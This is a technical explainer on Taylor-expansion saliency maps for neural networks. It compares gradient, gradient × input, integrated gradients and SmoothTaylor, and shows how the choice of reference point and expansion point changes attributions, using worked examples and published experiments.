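# Taylor-expansion saliency for neural networks: first-order attribution and the choice of a reference point

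## Saliency maps and the first-order Taylor approximation

A saliency map, or attribution, gives each input of a neural network a number that measures how much that input matters to a chosen output. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, and the map is usually shown as a heatmap over the image. Many methods compute these maps by approximating the network near one point with a linear function, then assigning each input its share of the change in that function. The linear function is the network's first-order Taylor expansion at that point, so the result is called a first-order map.

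Every map of this kind depends on two points in input space. We take the gradient at the expansion point and measure the change in output from the reference point, or baseline. Authors often set one or both to zero without saying so, and the choice can reverse the ranking of the inputs.

### Scores, softmax and gradients

A classifier takes an input x, which is a vector of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, and computes one raw number per class. These raw numbers are the scores, or logits, and the class with the highest score wins. The softmax function turns k scores into probabilities:

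p₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ))

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give exactly the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

Saliency methods usually explain a class's score rather than its probability. The usual reason is that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, even if its own score doesn't change. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) for a related technique, which synthesises an image that a network scores highly for one class.

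Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same function of the input to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For instance, adding 10x₁ to every score doesn't change the classifier's decisions or confidence, but it makes each score react much more strongly to x₁, and a saliency map of any single score will show this. Taking the difference between two scores removes the problem because the added function cancels.

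The gradient of a function f at x, written ∇f(x), is the list of its partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each one measures how fast f changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all of them in one backward pass.

### ReLU units and linear regions

Most of the networks in this literature alternate weighted sums with rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs max(0, z), so it leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. On the backward pass, it lets the derivative through if its input was positive and blocks it otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the network's gradient is constant.

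One example is a small network from *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025). It has two inputs and two hidden layers of three ReLUs each, and it computes f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)). At the point (1, 2) the output equals −x, so the gradient is (−1, 0) and only the first input matters. At (2, 1) the output equals −y, so the gradient is (0, −1) and only the second input matters. At (−1, 1) the function is flat, so neither input matters. Stargalla and colleagues find six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in use. This network has three regions if we count the pieces of the function, and seven if we count every pattern of active units.

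The derivative does not exist on the border between two regions. Practitioners mostly ignore this because the borders have measure zero, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes in a footnote. However, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, hold that a Taylor expansion does not apply to a deep ReLU network at all. They instead analyze networks with softplus units, a smooth approximation of ReLU.

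The borders also matter in practice because the gradient jumps when the input crosses one. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved an image in a random direction, by so little that the two ends of the path look identical to a person. The network classified every image along the path correctly, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply, even as a fraction of the largest entry in the gradient. Images that people cannot tell apart can therefore have very different gradients.

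### The Taylor formula

For a function of many inputs, the first-order Taylor formula around a point a is

f(x) = f(a) + ∇f(a)·(x − a) + ε

Here a is the expansion point and x − a is the displacement. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, so the middle term is a sum with one product per input. This sum is useful for attribution because each product belongs to only one input. The remainder ε is the error of the linear estimate.

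For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 4x₂ has value 1 and gradient (2, 4) at (1, 0). The displacement from there to (3, 2) is (2, 2), so the first-order expansion at (1, 0) gives an estimate for f(3, 2) of 1 + 2·2 + 4·2 = 13. The true value is 17, so the remainder is 4.

Including higher-order terms would shrink the remainder, but many of them involve several inputs, as in x₁x₂, and there is no obvious way to divide such a term between its inputs. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give this as their reason for keeping only the first-order terms.

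### The map of Simonyan and colleagues

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of a given image by their influence on a class score. If the score were linear in the pixels, f(x) = w·x + b, the size of each weight would indicate the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, so they approximate the class score near the image by w·x + b, where w is now the gradient of the score at that image, and rank the pixels by the size of their entries in w.

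To compute a saliency map, one runs the image through the network, picks a class, typically the top-scoring one, and backpropagates from that class's score to the pixels. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and the map uses the largest absolute value, so derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 give 0.7. For their figures, Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

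They interpreted the result as showing which pixels need to change the least to affect the score the most, and they expected these pixels to lie on the object. To test this, they entered a localisation contest with a network trained only on image labels, not object boxes. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and the least salient 30% as a sample of the background, then used a colour-segmentation algorithm to classify the rest. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on the localisation task. The maps therefore carry information about where objects are, though the segmentation step also contributed to the result.

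The absolute value discards the derivative's sign, which is sometimes informative. Smilkov and colleagues note that for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, a positive derivative is evidence for the class. For photographs, they got clearer maps without the sign, because it depends on whether the object is lighter or darker than its background. A dark ball on a bright background produces negative derivatives, while a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones.

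### Sensitivity and contribution

No step in this method uses the pixel's value. The 2013 map does not multiply the gradient by the image, although Montavon and colleagues wrote in 2015 that Simonyan and colleagues did this. The effect of leaving out the pixel's value is easiest to see in the linear case, where the approximation is exact and so approximation error cannot explain it. Let the score be f(x) = 5x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ + 1 and the input (0, 8, 1), which gives a score of 7.

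| Pixel | Value | Weight | Sensitivity (size of weight) | Contribution (weight × value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| x₃ | 1 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

The saliency map is brightest at the first pixel, which adds nothing to the score, and dimmest at the second, which contributes more than the total score of 7. The map correctly shows sensitivity, since raising x₁ by one unit would change the score more than raising either of the others, but it doesn't show how much each pixel contributed to the score.

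Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues illustrate the same point with an investment example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Suppose capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the multipliers and choose the second. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000.

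In images, the gap shows up as highlighted background. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) shows a picture of a scooter for which the sensitivity map highlights the empty street. Painting scooter-like shapes onto the street would raise the score, even though the street itself is not evidence for a scooter. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) distinguishes between what makes an image more or less a car, which sensitivity explains, and what makes it a car, which sensitivity does not explain.

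Whether to use the gradient alone or the gradient multiplied by the input depends on the question. Weather forecasters have long computed the gradient of a forecast with respect to the initial conditions, called adjoint sensitivity, to find where a small error would grow. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares the two quantities on a ReLU network that forecasts the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of chaotic flow whose trajectory circles in one of two lobes. Sensitivity peaks between the lobes, where a slight nudge decides which lobe the trajectory enters. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the variables x and y little credit in that same area, because both are close to zero there.

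Contributions, unlike sensitivities, raise the problem of how to account for the constant term. The three contributions in the table sum to 6, but the score is 7, because the constant term of 1 belongs to no pixel. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) state the problem generally in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. A linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters, so a map with D numbers cannot summarise it. For a linear model, explaining the difference between two outputs avoids this problem because the constant cancels, but it requires choosing a second input.

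Montavon and colleagues showed in 2015 that even the squared derivatives, a common variant of the sensitivity map, can be read as a Taylor expansion about a second input. This input, ξ = x − δ∇f(x), is a tiny step of size δ from x in the direction in which f falls fastest. Expanding f at ξ to recover f(x) gives a displacement of x − ξ = δ∇f(x). If f is linear over so short a distance, its gradient at ξ is the same as at x, so the first-order term for xᵢ is δ(∂f/∂xᵢ)².

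In the three-pixel example with δ = 0.001, the terms are 0.025, 0.001 and 0.004, which add up to 0.03. The remaining 6.97 of the score is f(ξ), which the expansion does not distribute to any pixel. Squared gradients therefore explain a very small change in the score from a reference nearly identical to the input, and only their relative sizes are meaningful.

### Two choices: where to take the gradient and what to compare with

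Explaining a larger part of the output requires moving the reference point x₀ away from the input x. The gradient can then be evaluated at either x or x₀, and the Taylor formula gives two different estimates of the same change in output.

With the gradient at the input:

f(x) − f(x₀) ≈ ∇f(x)·(x − x₀)

With the gradient at the reference:

f(x) − f(x₀) ≈ ∇f(x₀)·(x − x₀)

The second is the formula from above with a = x₀. The first comes from expanding at x, using the expansion to estimate f(x₀), and rearranging. Applied to f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 4x₂, with input (3, 2) and reference (1, 0), they give:

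| | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Gradient at the reference | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| True change | 8 | 8 | 16 |

This function has no term that mixes its inputs, so each input's true share is known, and the shares are equal. But for the same function, input and reference, one formula ranks x₁ first and the other ranks x₂ first.

If x and x₀ lie in the same linear region of a ReLU network, the two formulas agree and are exact. Otherwise, one can underestimate the change in output while the other overestimates it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Between x₀ = 0 and x = 2, the output changes by 1. The gradient at the input is 0, so the first formula gives an attribution of 0. The gradient at the reference is 1, so the second gives 2.

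Papers differ on where they take the gradient. Montavon and colleagues (2015) take it at the reference, which they require to be a root point, where f equals zero. Deng and colleagues take it at the input and let the user choose the baseline separately. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) also expands at the input, then estimates f(0) and rearranges to get gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's value by its gradient at the input.

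The literature sometimes conflates the reference point with the expansion point. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe gradient × input as the first-order term of an expansion around the origin, but the method expands around the input and uses the origin as its reference point. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, gradient × input gives 6·3 = 18, while the first-order term of an expansion around the origin gives 0·3 = 0. The true change from f(0) to f(3) is 9.

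## Gradient times input and the choice of zero

Gradient × input estimates how far a network's output would fall if its input features became zero. It follows from the formula above that takes the gradient at the input, with zero as the reference point x₀:

f(x) − f(0) ≈ x₁·∂f/∂x₁ + … + xₙ·∂f/∂xₙ

The attribution of feature i is the term xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. Setting only feature i to zero leaves this as the only first-order term. Each attribution therefore estimates the effect of zeroing one feature, and their sum estimates the effect of zeroing all of them.

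A single neuron with two inputs computes f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1). At (1, 1), the expression inside the ReLU equals 2, so the output is also 2. The gradient there is (2, 1), and multiplying it elementwise by the input gives attributions of (2, 1).

Each attribution correctly gives the drop in output when its feature alone is set to zero. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 2 to 0, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it from 2 to 1. Setting both to zero lowers the output by only 2, but the attributions sum to 3. This is because the linear estimate falls to −1, the neuron's bias, while the ReLU cannot output less than 0. The map therefore lacks completeness.

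### Zero as reference, zero as expansion point

Gradient × input uses zero as the reference point but takes the gradient at the input. Taking the gradient at zero instead gives a different map. At (0, 0) the neuron's weighted sum is −1, so the ReLU is off and the gradient is (0, 0).

| Gradient taken at | Gradient | Displacement from zero | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 |
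| Zero (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The true change is 2. One map overestimates it, and the other is blank because small changes around zero leave the neuron off, not because the inputs are irrelevant. With a bias of +1 instead of −1, the neuron would be on at both points and both maps would be (2, 1).

A more general reason to avoid the gradient at zero is that it is the same for every input. The resulting maps would multiply each image by one fixed set of weights, as if the network were a single linear model. The gradient at the input, by contrast, depends on which units that input activates.

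### Where the multiplication came from

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that people who work with linear models regularly multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to debug a prediction. It treats gradient × input as the natural analogue for a deep network.

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) applied an early version of gradient times input to text in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, to find the sentences that convey a film review's verdict. Their network represents each word by an embedding, a learned vector of ten numbers. To score a word, they imagine it encoded as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per dictionary word, equal to 1 for the word present and 0 for all others. They then take the derivative with respect to the entry for the word present, which equals the dot product of the word's embedding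 and the gradient at that embedding. For example, if a two-number embedding is (3, 1) and the gradient is (2, −1), the derivative is 3·2 + 1·(−1) = 5.

This 5 is the derivative with respect to the word's entry in the one-hot code. It is also gradient × input for the embedding, summed over the vector's entries, so it estimates the effect of replacing the word's vector with zeros. The two are equal because the word's one-hot entry is 1, and multiplying a derivative by 1 doesn't change it. Denil and colleagues differentiate the training loss, computed with the opposite of the predicted label as the target, and rank words by the absolute value of the score.

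They scored whole sentences in the same way, kept the top ones, and checked whether a separate classifier could still recognise the review's verdict. When they kept up to 20% of the sentences, the classifier was right on 82.84% of reviews, against 83.04% for full reviews and 73.20% for sentences picked at random. They did not test ranking by gradient size alone, so the comparison supports the method as a whole but not specifically multiplying by the input.

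Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, applied gradient times input to images and DNA. They described it explicitly as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, and reported that it improves saliency maps substantially. But they used it mainly for comparison with their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

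In one test, a network had to detect whether a sequence of 200 DNA letters contained both the patterns GATA and CAGATG. In the plotted sequence, DeepLIFT highlights both patterns, but gradient × input misses GATA. The letters were one-hot encoded, so gradient × input was again just the gradient for the letter present at each position, and multiplying by the input could not have helped reveal GATA.

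The 2013 saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues did not multiply the gradient by the input, but later papers disagree about whether it did. Denil and colleagues present their dot product as the same technique with a different objective, and Sundararajan and colleagues cite the 2013 paper for the product of gradient and feature values. Ancona and colleagues credit the product to Shrikumar and colleagues, which is consistent with the 2013 paper. The confusion may come from the linear model w·x + b that Simonyan and colleagues use to introduce their method, since the terms of w·x are products of weights and pixel values.

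### Recoding the input

Zero is a property of the encoding, and the encoding is often arbitrary. Suppose a preprocessing step replaces x₁ with u₁ = x₁ − 1. To compute the same function, the neuron needs a new bias:

2x₁ + x₂ − 1 = 2(u₁ + 1) + x₂ − 1 = 2u₁ + x₂ + 1

The input (1, 1) becomes (0, 1). The output is still 2 and the gradient is still (2, 1), but gradient × input changes from (2, 1) to (0, 1), so the first feature no longer receives any attribution.

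| | Original encoding | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) | max(0, 2u₁ + x₂ + 1) |
| Input | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Reference, in the original units | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The change occurs because zero in the new encoding is the point (1, 0) in the old one, as the last row shows. The method now estimates the effect of keeping x₁ at 1 and lowering x₂ to 0. This would lower the output from 2 to 1, and the attribution (0, 1) is exact.

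In general, adding a constant mᵢ to feature i, and adjusting the bias to compensate, adds mᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ to its attribution. If ∂f/∂xᵢ is not zero, some choice of mᵢ can therefore give the feature any attribution. For example, adding −3.5 to x₁ and 9 to x₂ and setting the bias to −3 makes the neuron's attributions −5 and 10. The input is then (−2.5, 10), and the output is still 2.

### Experiments with shifted inputs

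Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tried such shifts on networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on images whose pixels run from 0 (black background) to 1 (white stroke). They then built a second network with the same weights, gave it the same images with a constant added, and subtracted from each first-layer bias the amount that the constant adds to the neuron's weighted sum. The two networks therefore compute identical numbers from the first layer onwards, and both classify 98.3% of digits correctly.

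Kindermans and colleagues propose that since the shift does not change the model's predictions, it should not change the saliency map either. They call this requirement input invariance. The gradient by itself satisfies it, because the gradient is the same in both networks. Guided backpropagation and PatternNet, which modify the backward pass to recover the patterns that excite a neuron, also satisfy it.

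For methods that compare the input with a reference, the result depended on the reference and on the shift. Besides gradient × input, the experiments covered three such methods. Integrated gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two points. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), as tested here, implicitly uses a reference of zero at every neuron. PatternAttribution estimates a reference for each neuron from the training data.

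The first shift subtracted 1 from every pixel, and the second added a checkerboard image. For the third, Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat and computed the shift that would make gradient × input show the cat for one chosen digit. They limited this shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible.

| Method and reference | Shift of −1 | Checkerboard | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input (zero) | Map changes | Map changes | Map changes |
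| Integrated gradients, zero | Map changes | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, black image | Same map | Map changes | Map changes |
| LRP (zero) | Map changes | Map changes | Map changes |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map | Same map |

After the shift of −1, white strokes have the value 0 and the background has the value −1, so gradient × input assigns zero attribution to the brightest part of the digit. In the cat experiment, every method in the table except PatternAttribution produces maps in which a cat is visible. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, did not help because the average behaves like the underlying method.

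Kindermans and colleagues interpret the changed maps as false attributions. For gradient × input, both maps could also be right, each relative to a different reference image, because zero represents a different image in each encoding. The practical danger is that a user who sees only the map cannot tell which reference it uses. As Kindermans and colleagues note, a person would notice the cat in an image but might miss an equivalent distortion in audio or text.

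The black-image results support this reading. Kindermans and colleagues defined "black" as a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the data, and applied this rule after the shift. The rule gives the shifted version of the original black image when the shift is uniform, but not when it is a checkerboard. In the second network, the original black image becomes a checkerboard. Using it as the reference would have restored the original map, because adding the same constant to the input and the reference does not change the displacement x − x₀. Choosing an actual image as the reference and encoding it exactly like the inputs therefore protects integrated gradients against all three shifts.

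Kindermans and colleagues propose normalising the data before attribution to cancel the shift, which they say would fix many of the methods. Subtracting each pixel's average over the training set does this for any fixed image added to every input, including an image of a cat. It makes the maps consistent by fixing the reference at the average training image, but gives no reason to prefer that reference. PatternAttribution doesn't need this step because it relies on the covariance between a neuron's inputs and its output, which adding a constant does not change. Kindermans and colleagues warn that normalisation is not a systematic solution, since it would not be enough for some other transformations of the input.

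### What zero stands for in different data

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a setting of the method that carries hidden assumptions about what counts as a missing feature. With gradient × input, these assumptions come from how the data is encoded.

| Encoding | What zero stands for | What gradient × input cannot highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels from 0 to 1 or 0 to 255 | Black | Black pixels |
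| Pixels from −1 to 1 | Mid-grey | Mid-grey pixels |
| Pixels minus the training mean | The average training image | Pixels that match the average |
| Standardised table column | The column's mean | Average values |
| One-hot category | Category not present | Categories not present |
| Word embedding | A vector that belongs to no word | Words with vectors near zero |

Published experiments use several of these encodings. Simonyan and colleagues trained on images centred at zero, so multiplying their gradients by the network's input would have compared each photograph with the average training image rather than a black one. Ancona and colleagues scaled their images to between −1 and 1, which puts the black background of a handwritten digit at −1, as far from the zero reference as the white strokes. In one of their examples, integrated gradients gives high attributions to the empty space in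 the middle of a digit 0. If the pixels had ranged from 0 to 1, with the same zero reference, that space would have received zero attribution.

In tabular data, gradient × input can depend on the unit of measurement. If a linear model's score rises by 0.5 per degree Celsius, the method attributes 10 to a reading of 20 °C and about 147 to the same reading in kelvin. Standardising the column, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, removes this dependence but moves zero to the mean. A patient of average age then gets an attribution of zero for age, however strongly the model relies on it. In a standardised yes-or-no column, zero may represent a value that no patient has. If 30% of patients smoke, for example, it represents a smoking value of 0.3, where 0 is a non-smoker and 1 is a smoker.

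Zero can be a poor reference even for one-hot codes, where it means that a category is absent. An input with every category absent is not valid, and the network's output there is partly an accident of training. Suppose a neuron gives the DNA letters A, C, G and T at some position the weights 5, 1, 1 and 1. Since exactly one letter is present, subtracting 2 from each weight and adding 2 to the bias does not change the neuron's output for any real sequence. Yet the attribution of an A falls from 5 to 3, and that of a C falls from 1 to −1. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend subtracting the average weight, as here, because the all-zero input then produces the neuron's average response to the four letters.

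The all-zero word embedding is not a valid input either. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it as a reference point by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector represents a word with no importance.

### Values close to the reference

Any constant reference favours some feature values over others. Deng, Zou and colleagues argue in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) that it overrates features whose values are far from the reference and underrates those close to it, even when they matter to the decision. Consider two pixels with the same gradient of 0.01, one nearly white at 250 and one nearly black at 5. With a reference of zero, their attributions are 2.5 and 0.05, so the white pixel gets fifty times as much as the black one, although the score is equally sensitive to both. If the file format stored darkness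 instead of brightness, the values would be 5 and 250, and the dark pixel's attribution would be larger in magnitude.

Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is 0, gradient times input never highlights a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier correctly recognises the ball. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) reports the same problem for integrated gradients maps computed with a zero baseline, which mostly fail to highlight dark objects.

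The reverse problem is that bright shapes show up in the map whether or not the network uses them. Smilkov and colleagues warn that an edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how much of a map comes from the image by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and recomputing the maps. A bird's outline remained visible in the gradient × input map after they had randomised several blocks of layers.

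The signs of the attributions did change. The rank correlation of the signed attributions with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the ranking by absolute value stayed similar. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly permuted labels and again found the input's structure in the maps, most clearly for handwritten digits on a zero background. A zero background is blank in the map whether or not the network is trained, so a clean digit-shaped map is weak evidence that the network uses the digit.

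Deng and colleagues conclude that the displacement from the reference should be about the same size for every feature. The simplest way to do this is to use x + c as the reference, with the same c for each feature, but they concede that such a shift usually doesn't change the model's output. Equal displacements also undo the multiplication, because the attributions become the gradient times a constant, which is a sensitivity map. They also suggest averaging over many references at small random displacements from the input. These references are also close to the input, so they don't provide the comparison with an absent feature that motivated the product.

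### The case for zero

A low attribution for a feature near zero is usually correct when zero means that nothing is there, and is a mistake only when zero is a value like any other. For example, someone who has invested no money has earned nothing, whatever the rate of return. The same reasoning applies to word counts and lists of purchased items when the question is about what is present. However, a missing word can also be evidence, and gradient × input always gives it an attribution of zero.

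Sundararajan and colleagues say that people also assign blame by comparing with the absence of a cause. They look for a reference with a near-zero score and no signal of its own. For object recognition, they say a black image meets both conditions and an image of pure noise would also work.

Ancona and colleagues give another argument for choosing zero, based on the network's output. If all biases are zero and every activation function passes through the origin, as ReLU does, the all-zero input gives a score of zero for every class. They observe that the scores for this input are often near zero even with biases, and call the choice of zero "reasonable, although arbitrary".

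Using zero as the reference also takes little compute. Gradient × input needs one forward and one backward pass, and nobody has to design a reference. Integrated gradients needs the gradient at 20 to 300 points, by its inventors' estimate, and zeroing each feature in turn needs one forward pass per feature. For simple networks, gradient × input can be close to the results of zeroing each feature. On a digit classifier with tanh units, Ancona and colleagues found that it approximated those results better than the other gradient-based methods did.

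Most alternatives to zero share its main weakness. A standard network cannot leave out a feature without retraining, so some value has to replace it, and Ancona and colleagues point out that this value could also be a genuine input. For example, a temperature of 0 °C could be a real reading or the result of a broken sensor. For images, where a pixel's plausible values can be estimated from its neighbours, averaging over those values avoids the problem, but Ancona and colleagues judge this extremely slow and only marginally better than a fixed baseline.

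## How far the linear estimate is from the true change

A first-order map divides an estimated change in output among the inputs, so any error in that estimate, called the remainder, carries over to the map. In a ReLU network, the remainder is zero if the input and the reference point lie in the same linear region. If they lie in different regions, the gradient at one point does not determine the gradient at the other, and *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) concludes that the error then has no bound.

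The linear estimate can differ from the true change by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but its gradient at x = 2 is 0, so the linear estimate of the change is also 0. Multiplying the function by any constant c makes the true change c, but the estimate is still 0.

For a smooth function whose second derivative never exceeds M, the remainder at distance d is at most M·d²/2, so a nearby reference guarantees a small error. No such M exists for a ReLU network, because its slope changes abruptly at each border between linear regions. If its slope never exceeds L, the remainder is at most 2Ld. The true change is at most Ld, so this bound is always at least twice the true change.

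### Saturation

With c = 1, the function above is the standard example of saturation, in which the output levels off before the input reaches its actual value. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example to argue that gradients violate an axiom they call sensitivity. The axiom requires a non-zero attribution for a feature when the input and the reference differ only in that feature and give different outputs.

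The same thing happens in large networks. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, by the inventors of integrated gradients on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, examines a photograph that the 22-layer Inception network labels "fireboat" with a probability of 0.999961. Multiplying the gradient of this probability by the image and adding up the products gives only 0.000046. The map of these products also highlights pixels below a bridge that seem to have nothing to do with the boat. When the photograph is darkened step by step, the probability stays nearly flat above 20% of the original brightness. Almost all of the rise from black therefore happens in very dark versions of the image, while gradient × input uses only the gradient at the original brightness.

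Some of this flatness comes from the softmax, because a probability near 1 has almost no room to rise. We can remove this effect by switching to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability changes with its log-odds at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.000039 here, so the products add up to 0.000046/0.000039 ≈ 1.2 in log-odds. The prediction has log-odds of about 10.2, and a black image has negative log-odds because its probability is near zero. The linear estimate is therefore about 1.2, while the true change is more than 10. The heatmap would look the same in either unit, since the conversion divides every pixel's attribution by the same number.

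### Integrated gradients

If the gradient is informative at some brightness levels and not at others, one remedy is to average it over all of them, as integrated gradients does on the line from x₀ to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over the points x₀ + α(x − x₀), for α from 0 to 1

As α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ over all features. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives exactly f(x) − f(x₀), so the attributions are complete.

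For the neuron max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), gradient × input gave (2, 1), which sums to 3, while the true change was 2. At the point (α, α) on the line from zero to the input, the expression inside the ReLU equals 3α − 1. The neuron is therefore off for the first third of the line, with gradient (0, 0), and on for the rest, with gradient (2, 1). The average gradient is (4/3, 2/3). Since both displacements are 1, these are also the attributions, and they add up to 2. Software samples a finite number of points, which leaves a small error. With 50 evenly spaced points ending at the input, 34 fall where the neuron is on, and the sum is 2.04.

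Completeness fixes the sum but not the shares. Any path from the reference to the input gives a complete map, and different paths divide the same change differently:

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Raise x₁ first, then x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Raise x₂ first, then x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average of the two orders | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

The last row is the Shapley–Shubik method, which economists use to share costs. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but they concede that choosing it over the average over orders is somewhat subjective. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a reference of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole change to x₁, while Shapley–Shubik attributes half to each input.

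Integrated gradients still needs a reference point as the start of its line, and changing that point changes the map. If the reference has a near-zero score, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, the attributions add up to roughly f(x) and can be read as dividing up the output itself. This condition narrows the choice of reference, but many inputs can meet it.

The path also affects how the map responds to changes in the input. Srinivas and Fleuret give an example with a reference of zero, and it also works for the continuous function x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·max(0, x₁ − 1) − 2·max(0, x₂ − 1). When both inputs exceed 1, this function equals 3x₁ + x₂, so the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The ranking reverses within a single linear region because the first part of each path crosses a region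 where the output is more sensitive to x₂. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. It is a flaw if the map is meant to show sensitivity at the input, but not if it is meant to account for the change in output from the zero reference.

### SmoothTaylor

Another way to use many expansion points is to scatter them around the input. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* draws random points z near x, computes (xᵢ − zᵢ)·∂f(z)/∂xᵢ at each one, and averages the results. Each z is both the expansion point and the reference point, so the user chooses how to draw the points instead of picking a baseline image. The paper draws them by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value.

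The result depends heavily on σ. If all the points fall in the input's linear region, they share one gradient and their displacements average to zero, so the map contains only sampling noise. For the saturating unit at x = 2, the expected attribution is about 0.0005 with σ = 0.3, 0.24 with σ = 1 and 0.70 with σ = 2. It grows because more points land below x = 1, where the function still has a slope. If σ is too large, the points are so far away that their linear estimates give little information about x.

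The experiments show the same pattern. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the most salient squares were replaced with noise, one after another, and the area under the curve of the class score was measured. A lower area is better because it means the saliency map found regions the network depends on. The SmoothTaylor rows with a fixed σ use 100 points per image.

| Method | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 |
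|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 23.63 | 22.87 |
| Integrated gradients, one noise image as reference | 21.51 | 21.05 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.0001 | 23.45 | 23.00 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.5 | 21.25 | 21.00 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 2 | 23.54 | 24.48 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ tuned for each image | 19.55 | 19.30 |

Replacing the black reference with noise improves integrated gradients almost as much as switching to SmoothTaylor with σ = 0.5. The last row looks much better, but the tuning procedure searches for the σ that minimises this same area, so that result isn't an independent test. SmoothTaylor's clearer advantage is that its maps are smoother.

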